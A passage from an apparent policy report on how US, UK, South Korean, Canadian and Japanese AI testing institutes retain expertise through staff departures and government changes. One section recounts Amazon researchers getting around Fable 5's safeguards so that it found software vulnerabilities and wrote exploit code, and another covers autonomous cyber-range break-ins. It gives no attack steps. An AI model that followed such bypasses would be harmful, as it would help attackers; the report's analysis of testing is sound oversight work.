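Staff departures do little damage to these records if the team saved the test settings along with the scores. Without the settings, a later reader could mistake the effect of a better prompt for that of a more capable model. The reader may also be unable to repeat the old test, because developers withdraw old models.

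### Clearances and contacts

A security clearance belongs to one person and depends on a job that requires it. It does not go out of date as models change, but a tester who leaves loses access to classified material, and a successor without a clearance may wait months for one. The classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 make clearances more important. The tests also narrow the choice of recruits, because non-citizens, whom NIST can hire, normally cannot get a US clearance.

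Personal contacts are the least durable part of a testing body's technical knowledge, because they can be lost when either person changes jobs. An agreement may commit a company to providing a model without safeguards, but one of the company's engineers still has to set it up and answer questions when it behaves oddly.

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, the institute measured what the American models could do by running versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards turned off. These safeguards are filters around a model, separate from the refusals it learns in training. Ordinary customers cannot turn them off, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have arranged this access. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so the institute ran copies on its own cloud servers and needed no help from the developers. An institute that lost its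 contacts at AI companies could therefore still test Chinese open-weight models thoroughly while learning much less about American ones.

### How quickly a small team can forget

If each member of a team has a 15 per cent chance of leaving each year and nobody replaces those who leave, then on average 72 per cent of the team (0.85 × 0.85) remains after two years. If the chance is 40 per cent, 36 per cent remains. These are not the institute's actual rates, but NIST as a whole shrank by about 17 per cent in the recent cuts, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, by nearly 40 per cent.

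Suppose only two people know how to run a particular test. At the lower rate, each has a 28 per cent chance of leaving within two years, so the chance that both leave is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8 per cent, and the chance that at least one remains is 92 per cent. At the higher rate, the chance that at least one remains is 59 per cent.

| After two years | 15% leave each year | 40% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
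| One particular person remains | 72% | 36% |
| At least one of two remains, if they leave independently | 92% | 59% |
| Someone still knows the test, if a lone survivor trains a second person after one year | 96% | 71% |
| At least one of two remains, if they always leave together | 72% | 36% |

At the higher rate, six people would have to know the test to protect it as well as two do at the lower rate. If the institute had ten tests, each known to a different pair, it would lose about four of them on average.

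A mass dismissal is worse, because it can remove both people on the same day. The second person then provides no protection, and the chance that the test survives falls from 59 to 36 per cent. Nobody is left to train a replacement. Written instructions and a partner outside the agency help most in this case, because they do not depend on either person staying.

These calculations assume that everyone who knows a test can run it equally well, which is rarely true. If one of the two people wrote the test and the other has only watched it being run, the protection is weaker than calculated.

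### The instruction to stop publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June 2026, which relied on unnamed sources. According to the report, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The institute would keep evaluating models and share the results with other agencies.

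The instruction came amid fears that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears are a good reason to withhold some details. An account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and criminals could use even a high score to choose which model to target. But the institute could leave out the dangerous details and still publish its main findings, as it and the UK institute did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

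The order had also caused a dispute over who should do the testing. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. The pause therefore kept the institute's findings from the public while other agencies were taking over part of its role.

On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and called its cybersecurity expertise critical. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the officials to let the institute work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". This modest request left them free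 to keep sensitive results secret.

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, had a narrower complaint. In his August letter, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he cited a report that the institute no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the institute to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves it some discretion. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports Khanna's complaint, since it covers general ability, hacking, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. Khanna also asked about reports that the institute had removed documents on its testing agreements.

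### What the institute published afterwards

The institute has continued to publish assessments, so reports that it stopped are too broad. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in mid-August.

Either the pause ended early or it did not apply to Chinese models. An exception for Chinese models is more likely, because the first two assessments came out while officials were still working on the testing framework the order required. The security argument is also weaker for a model that anyone can download. Budd's letter may have helped, but only the timing suggests it did.

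The pause may also have changed less than the headlines implied. Since the joint reports of 2024, every model assessment in NIST's news about the institute has been of a Chinese model, with results for American models appearing mainly as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for instance, reports that Mythos Preview captured 57 per cent of the available points on ExploitBench, against 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. The public still learns something about the strongest American models from these comparisons, but they do not replace a full report on an unreleased model, which could also explain what the developer fixed.

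After the GLM-5.3 assessment, the institute's output shifted to methods. It issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and in November it released its draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. In July, NIST had also announced a new evaluation platform that uses data unavailable elsewhere to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Published guidance helps preserve technical memory because new staff and outsiders can learn from it, but guidance alone doesn't show whether the institute still applies it well.

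### The June dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government urgently needed a technical judgement in the same week that the pause was reported. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls the next evening, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

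Officials needed to know how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

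Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside cybersecurity experts also wrote to the administration to say that other leading models had the same problem. A testing body with working software, records of older models and a contact at Amazon could probably have made this comparison within a few days, perhaps within hours.

It is unclear whether anyone in government tested the safeguards before the controls took effect. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) cites reports that officials had themselves found ways around the safeguards. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* traces the alarm to Amazon and quotes a US official who said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, which could have been before or after the decision. The government's letter did not explain its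 security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The government should already have known a lot about the safeguards. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute and private testers were among those who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards before launch, and that the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release. If so, the officials who imposed the controls either did not consult the government's earlier testers or were not persuaded by them. Retaining expert staff would not by itself solve either problem.

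The decision also had non-technical reasons. A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials were also angry that Anthropic had earlier given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had withdrawn that access without being threatened, and had not refused to fix the jailbreak.

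The institute did help resolve the dispute. Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions, which included the NSA, Cairncross's office, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and argued that it had already solved the problem. According to the US official, the institute and the NSA found its changes inadequate, and the company made more. Anthropic built a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, says this followed a review of the national security concerns.

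Anthropic says the institute's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is compatible with the official's account, since safeguards can be strong overall and still let one technique through. In both accounts, the institute had people who could test the safeguards and whose opinion mattered. That is good evidence that it had kept at least some of its skill through 17 months of staff losses and leadership changes.

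The episode also showed that the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a scale with four criteria: how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily someone can use it, and how easily others can find it. With a published scale, such decisions would depend less on which experts are involved. The government should have its own experts check the scale first, since a developer that helps write it has an interest in low scores.

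### Whether expertise disappeared or moved

The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the "gutting of agencies" undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI risks. The evidence that the institute lost leaders and outside contacts is stronger than the evidence that it lost testing ability. Its staff ran detailed tests in July and worked with the UK institute on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. However, three assessments published in one summer do not show how many people did the work, how tired they were or what they had to leave undone.

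Authority has certainly moved towards classified agencies. Executive Order 14409 directed the NSA, with the Treasury and CISA, to develop classified hacking tests and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". There is no sign that the institute's testers moved to the NSA. The NSA probably relies mostly on its own specialists, who know a great deal about breaking into networks but may have less practice with prompts, scaffolds and model refusals. If the institute and the NSA work together, as they did in June, the government may now have more expertise in AI-assisted hacking than it had in 2024. Work on other risks, such as biological weapons, may not have benefited, since the order leaves them out.

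The public can check little of this. Officials finished the testing framework by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would release it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The NSA can pass classified records to new staff who hold clearances. But if it lost its specialists too, universities and the UK institute could help less with rebuilding the work than they could with Inspect, whose code anyone can read.

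## The UK institute through a change of government

The UK institute has worked under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created it in 2023. Keir Starmer kept it after Labour won the July 2024 election, and Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, moved it closer to his office. Its name and most of its leaders have changed, but it has many more technical staff than in 2024 and still tests the most capable models. The most serious threat to that testing came from the US government.

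### From Sunak's taskforce to the Cabinet Office

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. He recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June 2023 he launched a taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to build a team of AI researchers inside government. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, he turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had also created that year.

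| Period | Prime minister | Minister | Home | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to July 2024 | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan | DSIT | Oliver Ilott |
| July 2024 to September 2025 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle | DSIT | Ilott, until August 2025 |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Keir Starmer | Liz Kendall | DSIT | Adam Beaumont (interim) |
| Since July 2026 | Andy Burnham | Kanishka Narayan | Cabinet Office | Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete from August |

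Labour's most visible change to the institute was its name. Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

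The institute's work changed less than its name. It had been testing models' hacking and biology skills since 2024. As the AI Security Institute, it still lists research on how AI might influence people's views, alongside its work on controlling AI systems, and it has since published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*. Some of this research had no obvious place in the US institute's new mission of June 2025.

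Under Labour, the institute also signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in September 2025 the British and American governments agreed that their institutes would exchange staff, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

Donelan had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee not to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, but Labour did not deliver it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The following month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards, including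 the lack of any legal power to demand access to models. The institute therefore still needs developers' consent for access, as it did under Sunak.

### Money and staff

The taskforce had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament. By May 2024, two months before the election, the institute had more than 30 technical staff. That number roughly tripled under Labour, and DSIT (2026) reported over 100 in its accounts for 2025–26. DSIT also said that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

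The New York Times puts the government's total backing at £360 million, about five and a half years' funding at the current £66 million a year. It also puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, which is hard to reconcile with the official figure of more than 100 technical staff plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The official figure is probably more accurate.

There seems to be no public count of the technical staff who have left. Headcount could have grown despite high turnover, since new recruits may have replaced experienced testers. Some staff describe their work as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to spend their whole career there. If everyone served for two years, the institute would have to recruit about 50 people a year to maintain a staff of 100. The growth in headcount is good evidence that the institute can attract specialists, but not much evidence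 of how long they stay.

### A new department in July 2026

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT within two days. The government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the drive to use AI in public services (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce in a new office that serves him and the cabinet.

Two technology industry groups had warned him that splitting up work such as the institute's "risks slowing momentum", according to pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department*. The Institute for Government thought DSIT had made sense as a department because it brought related policies together. A team usually loses some time when it moves between departments, because it has to deal with new managers and new pay and security systems.

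The institute lost its department but kept a minister who knew its work, now in a more senior post. Narayan, who had been responsible for the institute since September 2025, became minister for artificial intelligence with the right to attend cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026).

### Leaders who left, moved or came back

Nitarshan Rajkumar, a civil servant who had helped create the institute and the Bletchley Park summit, was the first well-known departure after the election. He left in August 2024 after two years in government. In a statement quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, he called the work "an honour and a privilege" and did not criticise the new government. The timing alone is weak evidence that the election caused his exit.

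Ilott, the founding director, left the institute for a promotion, becoming DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists the institute among his responsibilities, so his successor could ask him how the institute had worked before, at least until Burnham abolished DSIT.

That successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British agency that gathers electronic intelligence. He ran the institute for about 11 months on an interim basis and then returned to GCHQ.

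Henry de Zoete, who replaced him as head of the institute in August 2026, had been Sunak's adviser on AI and had led the institute's creation. He left government when Sunak lost office in July 2024 and went to the University of Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Labour brought him back in March 2026 as an adviser on investment and AI. Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* quotes a government spokesperson calling him "one of the UK's leading voices on AI".

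Nate Burnikell, the institute's new chief strategy officer, had been head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and had since held several leadership posts at the institute, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Most recently he had led its research and evaluation teams. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* nevertheless presented him as another recruit.

Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, gave up her full-time work at the end of September 2026 because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI since August 2025. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

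Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, announced in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons. He was moving back to the San Francisco area to start a non-profit that would study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job so far and said he would remain an adviser.

Irving had come from Google DeepMind expecting to give up technical safety research to advise on policy. He now thinks he was wrong to expect this, because safety teams inside AI companies tend to pursue a narrow set of strategies and independent researchers can try others. He credits the institute's success partly to its access to very senior decision makers and to the unusually direct use of its research in policy. In his first few days, for instance, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the safety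 commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. He also found that the institute faced less bureaucracy over time, because officials gave it more freedom with each success.

He was recruiting his own successor when he wrote this, so he had reason to be positive. But his account fits Gailmard and Patty's model, in which influence over decisions gives experts a reason to stay.

In 2026, the director, the chief technology officer and the chief scientist all left or announced that they would. That is heavy turnover for one year, and it makes the institute look less stable than one would think from its headcount. The institute handled the turnover better than its American counterpart did, because two of its founders took over and two of the departing officials stayed on as part-time advisers. Losing Leung and Irving could still weaken it later, since neither de Zoete nor Burnikell seems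 to have their background in AI research.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Matt Clifford advised governments of both parties. He was Sunak's representative for the Bletchley Park summit, wrote Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan and was Starmer's adviser on AI until July 2025. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on high-risk research.

On 2 September 2026, Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, a role dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to keep his ARIA post. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied that officials had known of Clifford's plan since 31 July and had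 agreed safeguards with him, but that he had decided on 6 September to resign.

Clifford wrote that he did not want the new job to "become a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". The Guardian instead described senior MPs as having forced him out (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). McDonald let him stay until 6 November for a handover, on condition that ARIA entered no partnerships with Anthropic before then and reported on the safeguards every fortnight.

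Clifford's new employer gains someone who knows how British ministers make decisions about AI, much as American companies did when they hired Biden's officials. But he had left Downing Street more than a year earlier and was a policy adviser rather than a tester, so his move is not evidence that the institute is losing technical staff to developers.

### Access to American models

In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By September that position looked much less secure.

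Anthropic declined to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

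Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude from these 17 days that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. They are right, and a British law would only partly solve the problem. Parliament could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but a company given a conflicting American instruction might delay its British release. A foreign government could interrupt the institute's early access with a request, even if the institute kept all its testers.

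### Testing OpenAI's models in late 2026

The best evidence that the institute kept its skills is a test it reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely run attacks. This one imitated a well-protected company, and the institute had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

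In a year when it was replacing most of its leaders, the institute built a test hard enough to separate two generations of OpenAI's models. The models had the advantage of facing no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more initial access than the testers had intended. The mistake makes the result less reliable as a measure of the models, but the testers disclosed it, as a competent team should.

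The testers also ran both models with their safeguards off, so OpenAI was probably still cooperating after the dispute with the White House. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the report came out, so the report alone does not show that the institute had the model before the public did. The report also covers only hacking, so it does not show whether the institute's biology or alignment teams are equally strong.

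### Why the institute survived

Labour had little reason to dismantle the institute in 2024. It was cheap and less than a year old, and Labour wanted stricter rules for AI companies than the Conservatives did. The institute's survival that summer is therefore weak evidence that its design protected it. Ministers' later decisions and the specialists' own choices are more informative.

Few posts were political, so the election did not automatically remove the staff. De Zoete, as the prime minister's adviser, left with Sunak, while Ilott and the research teams stayed. But civil service rules protect staff more than the organisations they work for. Burnham broke up DSIT in two days and could have closed the institute just as easily, since no law requires it to exist.

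Pay and hiring freedom matter mainly to the specialists, so Labour's attitude is largely irrelevant here. The institute can pay staff other than its senior leaders up to £145,000. That is generous for the British civil service, but at about $195,000 it is roughly the top of the main US federal pay scale, so high pay can't explain why the British team grew while the American one struggled. Freedom to hire quickly probably helped more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. But the AI talent surge in the United States also hired quickly, and that did not protect its recruits once a new government wanted to shrink the workforce.

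Support from both parties is hard to separate from the claim that Labour had no reason to act, because the two are largely the same fact. Labour also kept the Incubator for AI, another unit from Sunak's time, which builds AI tools for public services, so the UK institute was not a special case. The incubator had grown to more than 40 staff, according to Civil Service World's *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*. But in August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for computing and AI, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Labour's appointment of de Zoete is stronger evidence of cross-party support than its decision to keep the institute, because ministers had to choose him over other candidates.

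Labour was also willing to intervene at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Turing was founded in 2015 and is a charity with its own board, so it is formally more independent than the UK institute. Lloyd (2025) told the House of Lords, in *Alan Turing Institute*, that Kyle had written to its chair in July 2025 proposing a shift towards national security, defence and "sovereign capability". The Turing had also worked on health and the environment, and its management was already cutting the number of projects. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned that year, and both directors of its public policy programme left. In *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, one employee told Times Higher Education that Innes's resignation "alone won't fix the Turing". Staff were unhappy with their leaders as well as with the minister,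 so Kyle's letter does not explain the whole crisis. Still, he pushed both bodies towards security within six months. The UK institute could carry on because it was already doing much of what he wanted, while the Turing had to drop work that its staff valued.

Access to senior officials helps explain what happened in 2026 better than in 2024, when the institute's closest ally in Downing Street had just left. Leung restored that link in 2025 by advising Starmer while still working at the institute. Burnham brought the institute closer to him when he reorganised the government. On 29 November 2026 its directors warned him by letter that companies were using AI to build their next models, and he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The letter also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety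 methods (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham published it the same day. The government would have had little reason to publicise such an awkward message if it had wanted to keep the institute only for show.

The institute's new name and Beaumont's appointment both came after the election, so ties to the security services cannot explain why the institute survived it. Those ties may have protected it afterwards by linking research on AI risks to a duty that no government can easily abandon. Their drawback is that the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot check that part of its work.

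The institute had published few results by July 2024, so they probably played a small part in Labour's first decision. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, and other countries' testers were using its Inspect software. Closing it then would have meant giving up something ministers could see working. But no British government that opposes the institute's work has yet taken office, and such results might not impress one that saw AI testing as an obstacle to growth.

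## Institutes in other countries

South Korea, Canada and Japan have each changed national leaders since they founded AI safety institutes in 2024. All three institutes still have their original names, and South Korea's and Japan's still have their first directors. But power passed to a different party only in South Korea, so the institutes in Canada and Japan faced an easier test than those in Britain or the United States.

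### South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced on 12 November 2024 that Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, would be the first director of the country's institute. His term is three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. The institute opened on 27 November. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the National Assembly impeached him. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidential election in June 2025.

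Kim kept his post and was still director on 19 November 2026, when 김 (2026) interviewed him for the news site ZDNet Korea in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. His fixed term probably helped him stay, since it does not end with a presidency and a government that wanted someone else could wait for it to end in November 2027.

The institute also gained a legal basis during the crisis. On 26 December 2024, 12 days after impeaching Yoon, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which provides for an AI safety institute. The act took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD. Britain's institute has no such law. But Lee's party already held a majority in the Assembly that passed the act, so he had little reason to close the institute. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how well the law would protect it from a hostile president.

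The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory, and recruits through it. When the institute opened, Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that this arrangement had drawbacks, including too few staff for international work.

ETRI also has a new president, Park Se-woong, who began a three-year term in May 2026. That September he announced that ETRI would depend less on government-commissioned research and concentrate on national missions, with AI at the centre (송, 2026, *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”*). This could bring the institute more support or draw its AI specialists into other work.

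Funding has grown under Lee. In October 2025 Kim described plans to spend a sharply larger 2026 budget on more testing (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). For 2027 the science ministry has proposed 27.4 billion won for all its work on AI safety and trust, an increase of 36 per cent. The institute will get only part of this, because the total also covers deepfakes and ethics. The 6.1 trillion won proposed for models, computing and data is 224 times the safety and trust total (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). In 2024 the ratio was 36 to one.

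Only six of the institute's staff carry out technical evaluations, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), an article in a South Korean business daily. The headline figures for Britain and the United States are 200 and 34, but the British figure probably covers the whole institute, not just its testers, so the real gap is narrower. Even so, a team of six is vulnerable to departures. If each evaluator has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all six stay is 0.85 to the sixth power, or about 38 per cent.

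Kim told ZDNet Korea that testing for help with dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing for harm to teenagers, and that the institute cannot do every kind of test itself. He wants private firms to take on specialised evaluations. The institute has so few evaluators that a single resignation could end its work on a risk.

Kim is also concerned that the institute has no assured access to new models before release. It has evaluated models in the government's programme to develop South Korean foundation models, and it took part in assessments before the National Assembly and the large internet company Kakao put AI into use. But Kim said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to run a test, so South Korea must secure access through diplomacy and regulation. Without that access, an institute that keeps its director, staff and budget through a change of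 government may still be unable to examine the most important models.

The institute's mission has broadened. In 2025 Kim said that AI safety institutes in general were shifting from theoretical threats towards security risks such as malicious use. By late 2026 he also wanted the institute to handle harm that had already happened, and planned a website where the public could report it. These changes resemble the British institute's turn towards security, but Kim attributed the new work to the spread of AI agents, which can delete files or spend money, rather than to the change of president.

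### Canada

Justin Trudeau's government launched the Canadian institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. (The US institute adopted the same abbreviation, CAISI, seven months later.) Mark Carney, from the same party, replaced Trudeau in March 2025.

The institute has two parts. One works on projects for the government, including joint tests with other countries. The other is a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that funds scientists at universities and institutes. The Logic, a business news site, reported that C$27 million would go to CIFAR. That leaves C$23 million for everything else, or less than C$5 million a year.

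Both parts were a few months old when Trudeau left. CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024) announced the research programme's leaders in December, and CIFAR (2025) named its advisory council in February. Régis is a law professor at the University of Montréal, and Papernot studies the security of machine learning. Researchers like these hold university posts, so a new prime minister cannot dismiss them but can stop funding their projects.

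Carney's government chose to defend the institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a September briefing, gave the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, an answer to use if anyone in Parliament asked why the institute existed. The answer was that safety is critical to public trust in AI. In July 2026 the institute was still publishing guidance under its original name, and the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) described its job as evaluating advanced models and developing ways to test them.

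Some of the institute's language now resembles that of its American counterpart. Its official page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, links its work to the "responsible adoption of AI" and to innovation. But the page still covers the risks of advanced systems, and the government's decision to keep "safety" in the name suggests it has not lost interest in the subject. It is less clear who runs the government's half of the institute, or whether the original C$50 million is still the full budget.

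### Japan

Japan founded its institute in February 2024 on the instructions of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. Two more prime ministers from the Liberal Democratic Party have followed him, Shigeru Ishiba in October 2024 and Sanae Takaichi a year later. Official slides from the institute (J-AISI, 2026) show that Akiko Murakami has been executive director throughout. She is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings, so she does not depend on the government for her career, but she has a second demanding job.

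The institute's secretariat sits inside the IPA, an agency that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. In 2026 the IPA changed its name from the Information-technology Promotion Agency to the Innovation Platform Agency, but it kept its initials and continued to host the institute. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technical bodies take part in the institute's work.

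This arrangement spreads support for the institute across the government, so no single minister is likely to close it arbitrarily. It also makes the institute slow. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information, and says its many layers of governance make a quick response difficult. The report adds that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions have made it harder to recruit specialists, who are already scarce.

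In March 2026 the institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. The report puts the US institute at about 60, the British one at 200 and the EU AI Office at 60. These comparisons are rough. The South Korean article gives 34 for the United States, and the EU gives a much higher total for its own office, so the counts probably include different kinds of staff.

A cabinet plan of December 2025 called for roughly doubling the Japanese institute's staff immediately, but three months later the institute still described the increase as a future plan. On 10 July 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi promised to strengthen the institute and to review the law so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI (首相官邸, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026). A paper from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) had called the institute's budget and staff overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts.

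Much of the institute's output so far has been guides to testing and standards, though it also released free testing software in September 2025. It now plans to build up its own ability to evaluate models. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, about a week after Takaichi took office. The institute is therefore taking on more technical work under its third prime minister than it did under its first.

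The three institutes compare as follows:

| | South Korea | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of leader | Yoon to Lee, June 2025; new party | Trudeau to Carney, March 2025; same party | Kishida to Ishiba to Takaichi; same party |
| Director | Unchanged | Unclear for the government's part; two co-directors at CIFAR since December 2024 | Unchanged |
| Name | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
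| Host | Unchanged (ETRI, under a new president) | Apparently unchanged (innovation ministry, with research at CIFAR) | Unchanged (IPA, under a new name) |
| Budget | Up sharply in 2026 | C$50 million over five years; later changes unclear | Well below Britain's; trend unclear |
| Mission | Broader, with more on security and reported harm | Little sign of change | Moving from guidance towards testing |
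| Staff departures | No public figures | No public figures | No public figures |

The last row is the most important gap. In the United States, several leaders left the institute while most of the testers apparently stayed, at least at first. The opposite could have happened in South Korea or Japan, where many testers might have left unnoticed because the director stayed. Both institutes currently have specialists. They held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*.

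### The EU AI Office

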